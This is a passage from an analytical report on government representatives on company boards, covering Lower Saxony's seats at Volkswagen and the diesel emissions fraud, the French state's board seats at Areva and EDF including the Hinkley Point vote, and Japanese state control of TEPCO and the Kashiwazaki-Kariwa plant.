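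Germany repealed the cap and the appointment rights but kept the 80% rule. The Commission sued again, and Hamilton (2013) notes on a legal blog that the Commission objected to matching majority requirements still in Volkswagen's own articles. In October 2013 the court ruled for Germany and refused to impose $82 million in fines, Courthouse News reported. The 2007 judgment had condemned the 80% rule only in combination with the cap, which Germany had since repealed. A minority shareholder could therefore keep its veto, as Ciechanowicz (2013) pointed out in *Germany will uphold the veto over Volkswagen's strategic decisions*.

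Lower Saxony kept its two seats as well. It did not need the Act for them, since a company's articles can grant such seats.

### When ministers and employees vote together

Volkswagen's supervisory board has 20 seats, ten for shareholders and ten for employees. Lower Saxony's two members hold shareholder seats, but if they vote with the employees, they win 12 to 8. Volksstimme's *Lies zeigt Verständnis für unzufriedene VW-Mitarbeiter* describes the state and the employees as having a majority between them. When the state's members side with the other shareholders, the board ties, and German law gives the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, a second vote to break the tie.

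Twelve votes are enough to reject a restructuring plan that needs the board's consent, but approving a new or relocated plant takes 14. The ten employee members can block such a move without the state's help, so the ministers' votes matter more on questions that a simple majority decides. The 14-vote rule covers building and relocating plants but not closing them, so its application is open to dispute when managers end production in one place and expand it in another.

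Shortly before a vote on restructuring in September 2026, Volkswagen filled a vacancy on the shareholders' side of the supervisory board, according to *VW holt Marianne Heiß zurück in den Aufsichtsrat*. If the seat had stayed empty, employee representatives would have outnumbered the shareholders' members, including the ministers, by ten to nine.

### How the ministers learned about the emissions fraud

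Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with a defeat device, software that detected official tests and cut emissions during them. Outside the tests, the cars emitted more than 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxide, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, as McHugh reported for the Associated Press.

Outsiders noticed problems early. *Chronologie des Abgasskandals* (2017), the German environmental group DUH's own account, describes a meeting in or before July 2011 where DUH told the federal transport ministry about test-recognition software and a Volkswagen Passat's high emissions. According to DUH, the ministry replied that it knew about the software problem.

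In May 2014 the ICCT, a transport research group, published a study in which some Volkswagen diesel cars far exceeded emissions limits on the road. Volkswagen began talks with the American authorities, blamed technical faults, and recalled about half a million cars in the United States for a software update. On 3 September 2015 it gave the authorities a statement on the matter, and they announced the violations on 18 September.

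Nobody had told the supervisory board about that statement, according to the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *18. oder 19. September* (2017), a set of written answers from the state government to an opposition member. Stephan Weil, then premier and a member of the board's executive committee, heard about the fraud from the television news on the evening of 19 September. Volkswagen did not call him that weekend, even after its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, publicly admitted the cheating on Sunday. On Monday morning Weil's spokeswoman told the company that he expected to hear from it, and Winterkorn called soon afterwards. Olaf Lies, the economics minister and the state's other member on the board, said a week after the announcement that he had learned most of what he knew from the newspapers.

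The state government said neither minister had contacted Volkswagen over the weekend because they could expect the company to contact them. That excuse is poor because a supervisor can demand a report at any time, a power Weil himself described to a federal parliamentary inquiry in February 2017.

In that testimony, recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll 25 I*, Weil said he had known about neither the ICCT study nor the American recall. Managers handled vehicle approvals, which played no part in the supervisory board's work. They reported large recalls to the board but left out many smaller ones, depending mainly on the cost. The board had an audit committee to pursue suspected illegality, and the company had internal auditors, but Weil conceded that both worked only if someone reported the suspicion.

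His account is believable, but it also shows a weakness in the ministers' oversight. The board had repeatedly discussed Volkswagen's poor sales in the United States, yet its members did not learn that the company was recalling half a million cars there. Even without secret papers, the officials in Weil's office who managed the state's shareholdings could have watched American regulators and research for signs of trouble and given him questions to ask.

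### The claim that the chairman had warned them

According to German media reports in 2017, Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired the supervisory board until April 2015, gave prosecutors a different account. He reportedly said that an informant told him about the American investigation early in 2015, and that he passed this on to Weil and three other board members. Fox News' *VW denies reports board members got early warning of scandal* quotes the board's reply that all four rejected the claim as untrue. Weil called it "fake news", and Berthold Huber, another of the four, said he could swear in any court that Piëch had not raised the matter with him, Fortune (2017) reported. The two Israelis whom Piëch reportedly named as his sources also denied it.

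Six people denied Piëch's claim, and Weil told the inquiry that this proved Piëch wrong. The denials are not proof, because four of the six would have faced serious questions if they had confirmed his story. Piëch also had a motive for revenge, since he had lost a power struggle with Winterkorn in April 2015 in which Weil sided with Winterkorn.

Jones Day, a law firm the supervisory board had hired to investigate the fraud, found Piëch's claim "implausible", according to Volkswagen's account in Gardner Web's *VW Threatens "Measures" Over Ex-Chairman Piech's Diesel Cheating Claims*. The firm questioned hundreds of people and passed its results to the American authorities, but it was working for the board whose knowledge was in dispute. In February 2017 prosecutors said they were not investigating anyone who had sat on the board at the time of the alleged warning. Volkswagen pleaded guilty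 to crimes in the United States, but the plea did not establish what its managers had told the supervisory board. On the available evidence, Weil probably did not know, but neither the law firm's view nor the prosecutors' statement has the weight of a court's finding.

Secrecy makes this harder for voters to judge. When asked in the state parliament how Piëch had explained his break with Winterkorn, the government said that Weil had questioned Piëch about it several times, but that board confidentiality prevented it from disclosing his answers (Niedersächsischer Landtag, *Wie ernst und intensiv nahm Ministerpräsident Weil seine Aufsichtsratstätigkeit bei VW*, 2017). Sections 394 and 395 of the Stock Corporation Act allow a state's board members to report to the state, but when the premier is the board member, he reports largely to his own office.

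### The speech Volkswagen checked

On 13 October 2015 Weil addressed the state parliament about the scandal, after his office had sent the speech to Volkswagen's chief lobbyist and lawyers. This became public in August 2017, when the newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* quoted a Volkswagen employee who said the company had rewritten the speech and watered it down. "This was no fact check," the employee said, according to DW's *Lower Saxony premier says VW vetted Dieselgate speech* (2017). The Star's *German state premier on defensive over close ties with VW* (2017) reports that Weil was already facing an early election after a member of his coalition defected.

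Weil's office confirmed that it had sent the speech but denied that he had softened his criticism. It said it wanted to avoid legal or factual errors while lawsuits were pending in the United States, according to Fox Business' *German governor defends asking VW to vet speech on automaker*. This was a reasonable concern for a supervisory board member, since a careless remark could have cost the company money. Some criticism remained in the speech. Weil told the inquiry that he had called Volkswagen's failure to come clean with the American authorities after the ICCT study a fundamental error. In the same speech he called the company "a pearl of German industry".

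Critics thought Weil, as head of government, was deferring to a company he should have held to account. He had no authority over Volkswagen's emissions regulator, because vehicle approval is a federal task in which the states have no role. But public prosecutors in Braunschweig, in his state, were investigating the company. Weil said his government had made sure that he and Lies received no information from that investigation.

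Both readings can be partly true, because Weil had two jobs that called for different behaviour. As a board member he had good reason to consult Volkswagen's lawyers, but as a premier reporting to parliament on a fraud he had good reason to keep the company's lobbyist away from the text. He could have asked a law firm with no ties to Volkswagen to check the facts and legal risks. By early 2017 his government was using such a firm for advice on its board work.

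### Jobs, plants and the 2026 restructuring

Supporters of the seats say they protect jobs. At the end of 2024, Volkswagen and the union IG Metall agreed to cut more than 35,000 jobs in Germany by 2030 but ruled out plant closures and compulsory redundancies for the time being, according to *Die VW-Familie und der Abgrund*, an ngo-online commentary otherwise very critical of the company's ties to politics. The union negotiated those terms, but the ministers' votes probably helped, because managers who wanted to impose closures could not rely on a majority of the supervisory board.

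That protection faced a harder test in 2026. Lies was premier by then and represented the state with Julia Willie Hamburg, the deputy premier and education minister. In June, *Manager Magazin* reported that Volkswagen might cut up to 100,000 jobs worldwide, twice as many as planned, and close four German plants. Lies and Hamburg replied that the state would not agree to any plan that relied on closures, according to wallstreet-online's *VW-Großaktionär Niedersachsen lehnt Werksschließungen beim Autobauer ab* (2026). *Niedersachsen warnt VW vor Aushebeln der Mitbestimmung* (2026) reported that, before the board met, the state's economics minister warned Volkswagen not to undermine the Volkswagen Act.

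On 3 September the board unanimously approved a plan under which Volkswagen is to cut another 50,000 jobs. onvista's *Lies sieht in VW-Einigung 'zukunftsfähiges Konzept'* (2026) reports that the company could not promise competitive new production for its plants in Emden, Hannover, Zwickau and Neckarsulm, at dates between 2031 and 2034. Lies stressed in the state parliament that the board had only taken note of this and had not decided to close any plant. He also said it had not voted to cut 50,000 specific jobs, and that managers had calculated the figure from their cost and profit targets. Volkswagen is to produce a plan for its European factories by mid-2027, according to onvista's *Lies sieht VW vor langem und schmerzhaftem Umbau* (2026).

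The state's members won the plants more time but apparently did little to change the total number of jobs cut. The 50,000 cuts come on top of earlier programmes. If those also cut about 50,000 jobs, as the June report implied, the total is still around 100,000. The seats alone probably don't explain the reprieve either, since Zwickau and Neckarsulm are in other German states and received the same treatment as the two plants in Lower Saxony.

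By late November Lies, who as premier had a board seat and a fifth of the votes, was attacking the managers in public. They had terminated all the company's collective labour agreements and halted "Gamechanger", a project to modernise production in Wolfsburg for a future electric Golf. In a newspaper interview, Lies insisted that the project must go ahead, according to ecomento's *Lies macht Druck auf Volkswagen-Führung* (2026). HeadTopics' *Niedersachsen* reports that the head of the works council called the halt a blatant breach of the 2024 settlement.

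### Should ministers hold the seats?

Volkswagen's board members owe loyalty to the company, but ministers on the board also answer to voters, who may work in its factories. The interests of the company and the voters often coincide, because a plant with a good product serves both. But Lies and Hamburg publicly ruled out closures in June, before the board had voted on a final plan. That makes it harder to show that they later judged the plan on its merits for the company.

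Ministers can also help the company from outside the boardroom. Days after approving the restructuring, Lies called for lower penalties on carmakers that miss their carbon dioxide targets and for tariffs on Chinese hybrid cars, according to ecomento's *Olaf Lies kritisiert CO2-Strafzahlungen und fordert niedrigere Energiepreise* (2026). Any premier of a state with a large car industry might do the same, but voters cannot easily tell whether Lies is defending the state's economy or a company he is supposed to supervise.

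In September 2026 Sebastian Lechner, who leads the Christian Democrats in the state, demanded that Hamburg give up her seat. He wanted board members chosen for expertise, not seats divided between parties, the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Hannover* reported. She dismissed the demand. His argument has some force, because a minister with another department to run has little time to study engine software. An independent engineer could also question managers without having to defend the government's policy on jobs. But Lechner's proposal would not have solved the problem of 2015 by itself. An engineer might well have asked why half a million American cars needed new software, but the managers had not told the board about the recall.

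## State representatives on French company boards

A general law gives the French state seats on company boards, whereas Lower Saxony's two seats at Volkswagen come from the company's articles of association. A specialised agency manages the French state's shares. The agency repeatedly warned the government about trouble at the nuclear company Areva, but the government reacted too late. At the electricity company EDF, the board approved a very expensive project that the state's representative supported and every employee director voted against.

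### The agency behind the seats

The Agence des participations de l'État (APE) has managed the French state's shareholdings since 2004. In 2003, a working group had criticised the state for confusing its roles, giving managers too little direction and interfering too much in their work. The group's main proposal was to separate the state's role as owner from the rest of government, which Britain was also trying to do at the time.

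In *L'État actionnaire* (2017), the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, called the agency a real improvement and its teams widely respected. But the agency had only 53 staff, 28 of them responsible for particular shareholdings, and many had little business experience. The staff who followed the companies had been in their posts for 18 months on average, and their superiors for two years. A nuclear reactor takes far longer to build, so an official who hears about a delay is unlikely to have been in the post when managers promised the original date.

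In 2025 the agency told an inquiry by the lower house of parliament, the Assemblée nationale (2025), that it was following 86 companies. Of these, 72 were unlisted, ten were listed, and the rest were mostly old entities being wound down. The 20 largest employed just over 1.6 million people worldwide.

In 2014, the government set out its reasons for owning shares in companies. It wanted to protect national sovereignty, keep infrastructure and public services running, support strategic industries, and rescue companies whose collapse would endanger the wider economy. The Agence des participations de l'État says it redefined this doctrine in 2017 around three priorities. In the preface to the agency's 2016–2017 report, the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, said he wanted the state to concentrate on companies that contribute to sovereignty or provide a public service. The boundaries are still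 vague, and in an opinion on the 2026 budget the Sénat, the upper house, asked for a more precise doctrine for industry outside defence.

### Three positions with different powers

*Ordonnance no 2014-948* (2014), from the Ministère des finances et des comptes publics, sets the rules on board seats. An ordinance is a law that the government makes with parliament's permission. *Fiche 15. Sociétés et participations publiques*, a guide by the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser and France's highest administrative court, explains how the rules apply today.

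| Position | When the state can use it | Who chooses the person | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| State representative | Required if the state directly owns more than half of the company, optional above 10% | The state | Yes |
| Director proposed by the state | Reserved seats if the state owns 10% to 50%, and proposals in other companies where it has a stake | The company's shareholders or other competent body, on the state's proposal | Yes |
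| Government commissioner | Only if the state has a representative on the board under the rules above | The ministers concerned, after consulting the economy minister | No |

Legally, the state itself is the board member, and its representative acts for it with the same rights and powers as any other director. The state can still join the board with a stake below 10% if the company appoints it.

The number of reserved seats depends on the state's shareholding. If the state owns 25% of a company whose board has 12 members, not counting employee representatives, it can have up to three seats. If it appoints a representative, that person takes one of them, and the state can propose candidates for the other two. On a board with more than ten members, the state is entitled to at least two reserved seats, even if its shareholding is only 10%.

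Unlike an ordinary investor, the state can also appoint its candidates to these seats provisionally if the company refuses them. It does this by writing to the company, and the appointments last until the next general meeting. If the shareholders then reject the candidates, they have to leave, but the decisions the board took in the meantime remain valid. A government could therefore have its candidates on the board in time for an urgent vote.

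Employees hold a third of the board seats in companies that the state directly controls and that employ at least 50 people. They can form a large bloc against the state's directors, unlike at Volkswagen, where employees and the government's representatives often want the same thing.

A government commissioner is like a board observer but has a right to speak, and can explain the government's policy for the company's industry. The Conseil d'État recommends appointing commissioners only where public order, public health, public safety or national defence is at stake. It also recommends that the legal text creating each post define the commissioner's task and grant suitable powers. A commissioner could therefore tell a reactor company's board that the government considers a design unsafe, but would need a separate legal power to stop the company from building it.

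### Whose interests they serve

The ordinance is ambiguous about the directors the state proposes. They are subject to the same rules as the other directors, but they also represent the state's interests "as a shareholder". Read literally, that phrase covers the value of the state's investment but not a ministry's wish to save jobs or promote nuclear power. EDF's board rules were stricter and required every director to decide independently of any interest except the company's.

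According to the Cour des comptes, ministries still tend to treat a state director as a defender of the ministry's position, even when it conflicts with the company's interest. If ministries disagree, the government may settle the state's position before the board meets. This keeps the state's directors from contradicting one another, but it also means that they make up their minds before hearing the other directors. If the agreed position would harm the company, they must choose between defying the government and risking a breach of duty, a choice that UKGI's directors also face in Britain.

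The commissioner's position is easier. Ministers can expect the commissioner they appoint to present their policy faithfully, because the commissioner's role is to explain it and he or she has no vote to justify.

Officials have little financial reason to please the company, because the state receives the fees of its representative and of any civil servant it proposes as a director. Directors from outside government keep their fees up to a limit set by the economy minister. Directors whom the state proposes can receive the same legal protection as its civil servants, so they are less likely to have to pay for their own defence.

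### Areva and the warnings that ministers received

Areva lost nearly €9.5 billion between 2010 and January 2017. The Cour des comptes blamed a reckless expansion strategy, risky and poorly controlled investments, and managers who overestimated their ability to run large projects. The company had also lost industrial skills, and its governance was unsuitable.

The government's directors at the Post Office and Volkswagen missed crucial facts, but at Areva the agency saw enough to raise the alarm several times. Those in power did not act on its warnings. The auditors thought the state had every means it needed to restore order in the industry, because it owned most of both Areva and EDF and had authority over the public atomic research body. The state reorganised the industry and changed the companies' governance only in 2014 and 2015.

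The way France chooses executives helps to explain the delay. In companies that the state directly controls, the government appoints the chief executive by decree, on the board's proposal, and can remove them the same way. The Cour des comptes found that this gave executives a direct relationship with political leaders, which they could use to dismiss questions about their management, and cited Areva as an example. An official on the board who questioned the chief executive was therefore questioning someone chosen by more powerful people in the same government.

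A member of the Assemblée nationale later asked a former state representative on the boards of both Areva and EDF whether directors could really raise the alarm about such managers. The agency's record suggests that officials could raise it but depended on ministers to act. More board papers would not have solved that problem. A rule requiring ministers to answer such a warning in writing within a month might have helped, because ignoring the warning would then have left a record.

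The delay was expensive. A budget report of the Assemblée nationale puts the budgetary cost of restructuring the nuclear industry in 2017 at more than €8 billion.

### EDF's vote on Hinkley Point

Areva's troubles also affected EDF. The two companies had planned to build reactors at Hinkley Point in south-west England with a Chinese partner. After Areva dropped out, EDF took over Areva's obligations at the French government's request, AFP reported. EDF already had debts of €37.4 billion, and the project would cost £18 billion.

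EDF's board had 18 seats. According to France's financial regulator, the AMF (2020), shareholders elected 11 directors, including five proposed by the state, employees elected six, and one director represented the state. The state owned 85% of the shares, so it could decide all 11 shareholder elections.

EDF's board met on 28 July 2016 to take the final decision on the British nuclear project. Gérard Magnin, who had joined the board in 2014 at the government's invitation, resigned shortly before the meeting. He wrote that he no longer wished to support a strategy he disagreed with, according to AFP's *France's EDF faces crunch vote on British nuclear plan* (2016). He objected to France's promotion of nuclear energy at the expense of other options.

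The remaining directors approved the project by ten votes to seven. The lawyers Fabrice Février and Alain Lévy give the details in *Représentation du personnel* (2017), which reproduces a later court judgment. All six employee directors voted against the project because they thought EDF was too fragile and the project too uncertain. One independent director also voted against it. The state's representative must therefore have voted in favour, as must every remaining director whom the state had proposed, except possibly that independent director.

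EDF's *Hinkley Point C* (2016), a statement issued the same day, announced that the company could now sign the contracts. Within about two hours, the British government said it would review the project first.

An internal email from EDF's chief executive, quoted in the judgment, shows how closely the company had worked with the French state. EDF had called the meeting on 21 July with the state's approval. The state had told the company that Britain's new prime minister wanted "a few days" before deciding. Late on 27 July EDF learned that she wanted more time, and it cancelled the signing ceremony planned for the 29th. The chief executive wrote that he had not known about the review Britain was about to announce.

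Magnin's resignation let him distance himself publicly from the project, but it also removed a likely vote against it. That vote alone would not have changed the result, though it could have if three of the directors who voted in favour had stayed out of the vote, as a court later said they should have.

### The challenge over conflicts of interest

Five of the six employee directors sued to overturn the decision, as AFP's *EDF board members sue to overturn Hinkley Point plan* (2016) reported at the end of August. They argued that the chief executive and the state's representative had hidden Britain's intentions from the board, and that three directors had conflicts of interest.

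The Paris commercial court rejected the claim on 7 February 2017. The employees argued that the state's representative, who worked for the APE, must have known Britain wanted more time, but the judges found no evidence of this. They added that any disloyalty on his part would not have made EDF itself disloyal to its other directors. They also found no proof that the chief executive had known the delay would last months, or that the signing date would have changed anyone's vote.

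The employees had more success with their claim about conflicts of interest. One of the three directors also sat on Areva's board, another sat on the board of the construction group Bouygues, and the third ran Vallourec, a regular supplier to EDF. All three companies could benefit from Hinkley Point. The court held that a director had a conflict if an interest merely appeared to influence their impartiality. Under EDF's board rules, the three should at least have abstained.

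If they had done so, the vote would have been seven to seven. If Magnin had also stayed and voted against the project, it would have lost eight to seven. The state could still have replaced the directors elected by the general meeting and tried again, but it would have had to do so in public.

The court nevertheless let the decision stand. French law allows a court to annul a board decision only for breaching contract law or a mandatory rule in the relevant part of the commercial code. EDF's board rules and the voluntary corporate governance code it followed did not qualify. Février and Lévy complained that the court had recognised a breach without punishing it. They were among the lawyers in the case, so they were not neutral, but their criticism is reasonable because a rule that directors with conflicts must abstain gives little protection if their votes still count.

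The three directors' conflicts came from their positions at other companies. The claim did not address whether the state's representative also had a conflict, although the state controlled both EDF and Areva and wanted to save Areva. This question is more important for a government with several companies in one industry. Its representative may be under pressure to make one company cover another's losses, even without gaining personally from the decision.

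EDF's works council, which represents the staff, also went to court. In August 2016 judges refused to suspend the decision, according to EDF (2016). In September 2018, two years after the vote, an appeal court found that the company had not given the council enough information and ordered EDF to hand over a full report on the project (Energy Review MENA, *Paris court gives reason to the CEC on the Hinkley Point project*, 2018).

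Britain had much more effect on the terms because EDF needed its signature. Before confirming the project in September 2016, the British government asked EDF to promise not to give up control of the project company during construction without British approval (EDF, 2016). EDF's board voted again on 27 September because of the changes.

### Boards that are informed but do not decide

The Hinkley Point decision went to a contested board vote, but many directors of French state companies told the Cour des comptes that their boards had little influence. One described a board that "is informed of everything, but decides nothing". The directors explained that the state chose the managers and approved the strategy and budget itself.

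In April 2016, for example, the state required the national railway, SNCF, to run 33 return trips a day on a new high-speed line in the south-west. SNCF thought 13 would be enough and expected the line to lose money in any case. The state had promised local authorities more trains in return for help paying for the line, without involving SNCF in the agreement. SNCF's board could do little except note the financial consequences.

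Information could also arrive too late. Directors of the public broadcaster Radio France received plenty of documents about the renovation of its headquarters, but did not learn until late how much the costs had risen. The estimate was €230 million in 2004, and the final cost was expected to be about €430 million.

The state's need for money creates a further conflict. A director who represents the state as a shareholder should care about the company's long-term value, but the finance ministry may want cash this year. The state took €11.3 billion in dividends from EDF between 2010 and 2015, then had to put at least €3 billion back into the company. The Cour des comptes thought that immediate budget needs had influenced some of the dividends.

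A smaller shareholding can restrain the state, which then has to persuade other shareholders. The auditors found that companies in which the state held only a minority stake generally chose their executives better, using a nominations committee and having the board decide. But a minority shareholder can monitor a company too little. The Caisse des dépôts, a public financial institution, treated its minority stake in the bank Dexia as unimportant until the financial crisis, despite its expertise in lending to local authorities, which was Dexia's business. The bank's failure cost the French state and the Caisse €6.4 billion.

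David Azéma, who used to run the APE, came to doubt that these problems could be solved. In a paper for the Institut Montaigne, a think tank, he argued that the words "state" and "shareholder" were fundamentally incompatible. He thought that if the state wants to control a business, it should do so fully, under special rules that recognise how different it is from other owners.

The Cour des comptes preferred to make the APE autonomous and give companies more freedom to manage themselves. This would protect officials from some of the pressure from ministries, and might let them stay in their posts long enough to learn the business. At Areva, however, the agency had already given honest warnings, so autonomy would have helped only if the agency could also have replaced the managers without waiting for a minister.

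## Majority state control and nuclear safety at TEPCO

The Japanese government took control of Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) in July 2012, sixteen months after three reactors melted down at the company's Fukushima Daiichi plant. A state fund acquired just over half the votes, its candidates joined a new board, and its staff worked alongside the executives. This gave the state more power than any single official on a British or German board has had. Eight years after the takeover, guards at another TEPCO nuclear plant let a worker use a colleague's identity card to enter the control room.

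### What ¥1 trillion bought

The accident almost bankrupted TEPCO. Its net assets fell from ¥2.6 trillion before the disaster to ¥527 billion in March 2012, according to its *Notice Regarding Issuance of Preferred Shares by Third Party Allotment* (2012). TEPCO had to compensate the people it had harmed, dismantle the wrecked reactors and buy fossil fuel to replace nuclear power. A state fund, created in 2011 to help nuclear operators pay compensation, agreed to buy ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares ($12.8 billion at the exchange rate in Eco-Business' *Tepco under state control as government gets shares for cash*).

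The fund bought two classes of shares. It paid ¥320 billion for 1.6 billion Class A shares, which gave it 50.11% of the votes, and ¥680 billion for 340 million Class B shares, which carry no votes until the fund converts them. Each Class B share converts into the equivalent of ten Class A shares, so converting them all would raise the fund's voting share to 75.84%, well above the two-thirds majority that Japanese companies generally need to change their articles of incorporation.

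To go above two thirds of the votes, the fund had to consult TEPCO and get a minister's approval for a revised business plan. It also promised to reduce its votes to below half once it judged that the reforms were on course or that TEPCO could borrow on the bond market again. In their *Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2012), the Nuclear Damage Liability Facility Fund and TEPCO called this arrangement "temporary government control" and expected it to end in the mid-2010s. In March 2024 the fund still held all the preferred shares it had bought, which made up 54.75% of TEPCO's shares, according to TEPCO's *Stock Information*.

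The share agreement also gave the fund rights that did not depend on winning a vote.

| TEPCO's obligation | Matters covered |
|---|---|
| Get the fund's consent | Filing for insolvency, using surplus profits, changing its capital, issuing shares, reorganising the company |
| Consult the fund first | Agendas of general meetings, members of the nominating committee, board rules, the annual budget |
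| Report to the fund in writing | Events likely to do serious harm to its finances or to the business plan |

These rights protect the fund as an investor. The reporting duty would cover a reactor fault only if the fault threatened TEPCO's finances or the plan. The fund also received notice of each board meeting when the directors did, so it knew what the board was about to discuss, but not what managers had left off the agenda.

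### The new board and the official inside the company

All the old directors left or stood down at the general meeting in June 2012, and most did not return. The new board had 11 members, six of them from outside the company, according to TEPCO's *Announcement of Changes of Management Executives* (2012). Its chairman, the lawyer Kazuhiko Shimokobe, had headed the state fund's decision-making board. According to The Japan Times' *Bailout official to head Tepco* (2012), the prime minister had picked him in April, two months before the shareholders voted. The other outsiders included an accountant and executives from steel and chemicals. TEPCO listed no nuclear industry positions for any of them.

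The ministry official on the board, Takashi Shimada, came from the state fund. He sat on the nominating committee, which chooses candidates for the board. He was also an executive officer who assisted the chairman and jointly led the restructuring office, where staff from the fund worked with TEPCO employees. Shimada could watch managers prepare the board papers, whereas the British government's director at the Post Office had to rely on what executives chose to put in them. But Shimada was also helping to run the company he was supposed to supervise, so he would have shared the blame for any mistake he reported.

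The state's representatives at TEPCO did not stay long. Shimada left the board in June 2015, when TEPCO listed Keita Nishiyama on the nominating committee. Nishiyama left in 2018, and Ryuichi Yamashita took over his job as head of the liaison office with the fund. Three people in six years is still slower turnover than at France's shareholding agency.

The nuclear division changed much less than the board. Its head, Zengo Aizawa, and one of his deputies, Akio Komori, lost their seats as directors but kept their jobs. TEPCO had good reason to keep them, because it was still trying to stabilise the damaged plant and needed people who knew it. But the directors now depended on the division to report on its own safety, and nobody who ran the division sat on the board to answer for it.

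### What came from the money and what came from the seats

TEPCO began cutting costs before the state owned any of its shares. In November 2011 ministers approved an emergency plan that set out the fund's compensation aid and committed TEPCO to saving more than ¥2.5 trillion over ten years. The 2012 plan raised the target to about ¥3.4 trillion. TEPCO had therefore committed to roughly three quarters of these savings when the state could offer it money but had no voting rights or board seats.

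The state also used money to replace the board. The fund would pay for its shares only if shareholders elected its candidates. They did so on 27 June, when the fund had no votes because it did not pay until July. They could have refused, but TEPCO had told them that its debts might come to exceed its assets.

The fund's votes made the change hard to reverse. The voting share of Tokyo's city government, the largest ordinary shareholder, fell from 2.68% to 1.34%, and no rival group could outvote the fund. According to TEPCO, its chairman and president both left the board in 2017, and the fund could have blocked any successor it disliked. A majority owner can still be passive, as the US government largely was when it owned most of General Motors. Besides its majority, the Japanese fund had its own people inside TEPCO and a plan for them to carry out.

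The fund's financial hold on TEPCO grew as the estimated compensation for the accident rose. The 2012 plan put the figure at about ¥2.5 trillion, and TEPCO's *New Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2014) put it at more than ¥5 trillion. By January 2026 it was ¥13.67 trillion, according to a summary in Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026). Japan IR's *Regarding Fund Allocation from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) reports that TEPCO had received ¥11.48 trillion from the fund for compensation by March 2026, more than eleven times what the fund paid for its TEPCO shares. Because TEPCO depended on this money, it would have had to listen to the fund even if the state had never appointed a director.

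### A business plan that relied on a restart

TEPCO's largest remaining asset was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a seven-reactor plant in Niigata prefecture, north-west of Tokyo. By March 2012 all seven reactors had stopped. The plan that ministers approved two months later assumed that they would restart one by one from April 2013. Under the plan, the restarts and higher electricity prices would help turn an operating loss of ¥265 billion in the 2012 financial year into a profit of ¥348 billion two years later.

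The state and TEPCO budgeted for the restart before anyone could know whether the plant would meet Japan's new reactor safety standards, which did not take effect until 2013. The plan also made the national government responsible for reassuring local residents that a restart was safe. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary (Excerpt)* (2012) records that a journalist raised Niigata's caution with the government's spokesman the day after ministers approved the plan.

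The savings target created a second conflict, because executives had to meet it and an inspection that has found nothing for years is easy to postpone. One category of savings, averaging ¥48 billion a year, included "suspending/rescheduling construction and inspection". That category covered purchasing across the whole company and is not evidence that anyone skipped a check on a reactor.

The board also obtained two sources of safety advice from outside the nuclear division, which a lone government director could not have done. TEPCO's chart of the reforms, *原子力改革の体制*, shows both. One was a committee of monitors under Dale Klein, a former head of the American nuclear regulator. The other was an internal safety office that reported directly to the board. The directors therefore no longer had to rely only on the nuclear managers' account of safety.

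### The security failures

After the 2011 accident TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown", and an inquiry later examined how that had happened. The fund had not yet bought its shares in TEPCO, so the episode is much stronger evidence about the old management than about state control.

The failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa are a fairer test. TEPCO's *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所における「核物質防護事案」と「安全対策工事の一部未完了」に関する経緯と今後の対応方針について* (2021), a briefing for a local liaison meeting, describes a security breach there on 20 September 2020. A control-room worker took a colleague's identity card from an unlocked locker and gave the colleague's name at the entrance. Two guards thought something was wrong but did not stop him. One of them then registered the worker's identifying data on the colleague's card at his own discretion. The worker passed through two protected zones and reached the central control room.

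The mistake came to light the next day, when the system failed to recognise the card's owner. The same guard worked out what had happened, and TEPCO told the regulator that day. In February 2021 the Nuclear Regulation Authority completed its assessment and moved the plant into a closer inspection category. TEPCO also disclosed that the intruder-detection equipment protecting nuclear material had partly failed, and that the company had not finished some safety work. The regulator barred the plant from operating between 2021 and 2023.

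TEPCO's timeline of the card incident mentions guards, control-room staff and the regulator but no director, so it does not show whether the board knew how casually guards treated identity checks. Either directors knew about this basic weakness and had not fixed it, or the new reporting lines had missed it, perhaps because an office that monitors reactor safety does not look at how guards use a registration machine.

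A guard discovered the misuse, the company reported it, and the regulator imposed the penalty. The state had half the votes and could have replaced the whole board, but the regulator kept the reactors off using a legal power it would have had even if the state had owned no shares. TEPCO's first remedies were to make a security supervisor responsible for confirming identities and to stop guards from using the registration machine at the entrance. A general meeting or a board would rarely discuss either.

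### The restart and its position in late 2026

In 2025 TEPCO set up another body to advise on the plant, this time with a majority of outsiders. Its chair, Toshihide Sato, had run a nuclear plant for a different utility. According to TEPCO's *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所運営会議の委員構成* (2025), he can visit the site and observe meetings, and he reports to the board in person at least once a year. He gave the directors a source with the operating experience that the outsiders of 2012 had lacked. TEPCO reported that outsiders held six of the board's 13 seats by July 2025, so they had lost the majority that was central to the 2012 reform.

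Niigata's governor approved the restart on 21 November 2025. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025*, an article on Nippon.com, reports that alongside the approval, the national government would pay for all the evacuation routes and TEPCO would contribute ¥100 billion for new businesses and jobs. The routes would make an accident less deadly, but TEPCO's money would make the restart more welcome without improving the plant's safety.

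TEPCO started reactor 6 on 21 January 2026, a day late. Staff had found a setting error that stopped a control rod alarm from sounding, according to Yomiuri Shimbun's *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026). A headline beside Yomiuri Shimbun's *TEPCO Restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant in Niigata Prefecture after Delay* (2026) reported soon afterwards that the reactor had stopped again. In late November, Paraskova's *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (2026) described reactor 6 as TEPCO's return to nuclear generation.

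Reactor 7 will take longer. In January TEPCO was aiming to restart it around 2030, according to dpa-AFX's *TEPCO Restarts Nuclear Reactor In First Post-Fukushima Move* (2026). In November it announced a delay of more than a year because it had fallen behind in building a facility to protect the plant against terrorism, as Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reports.

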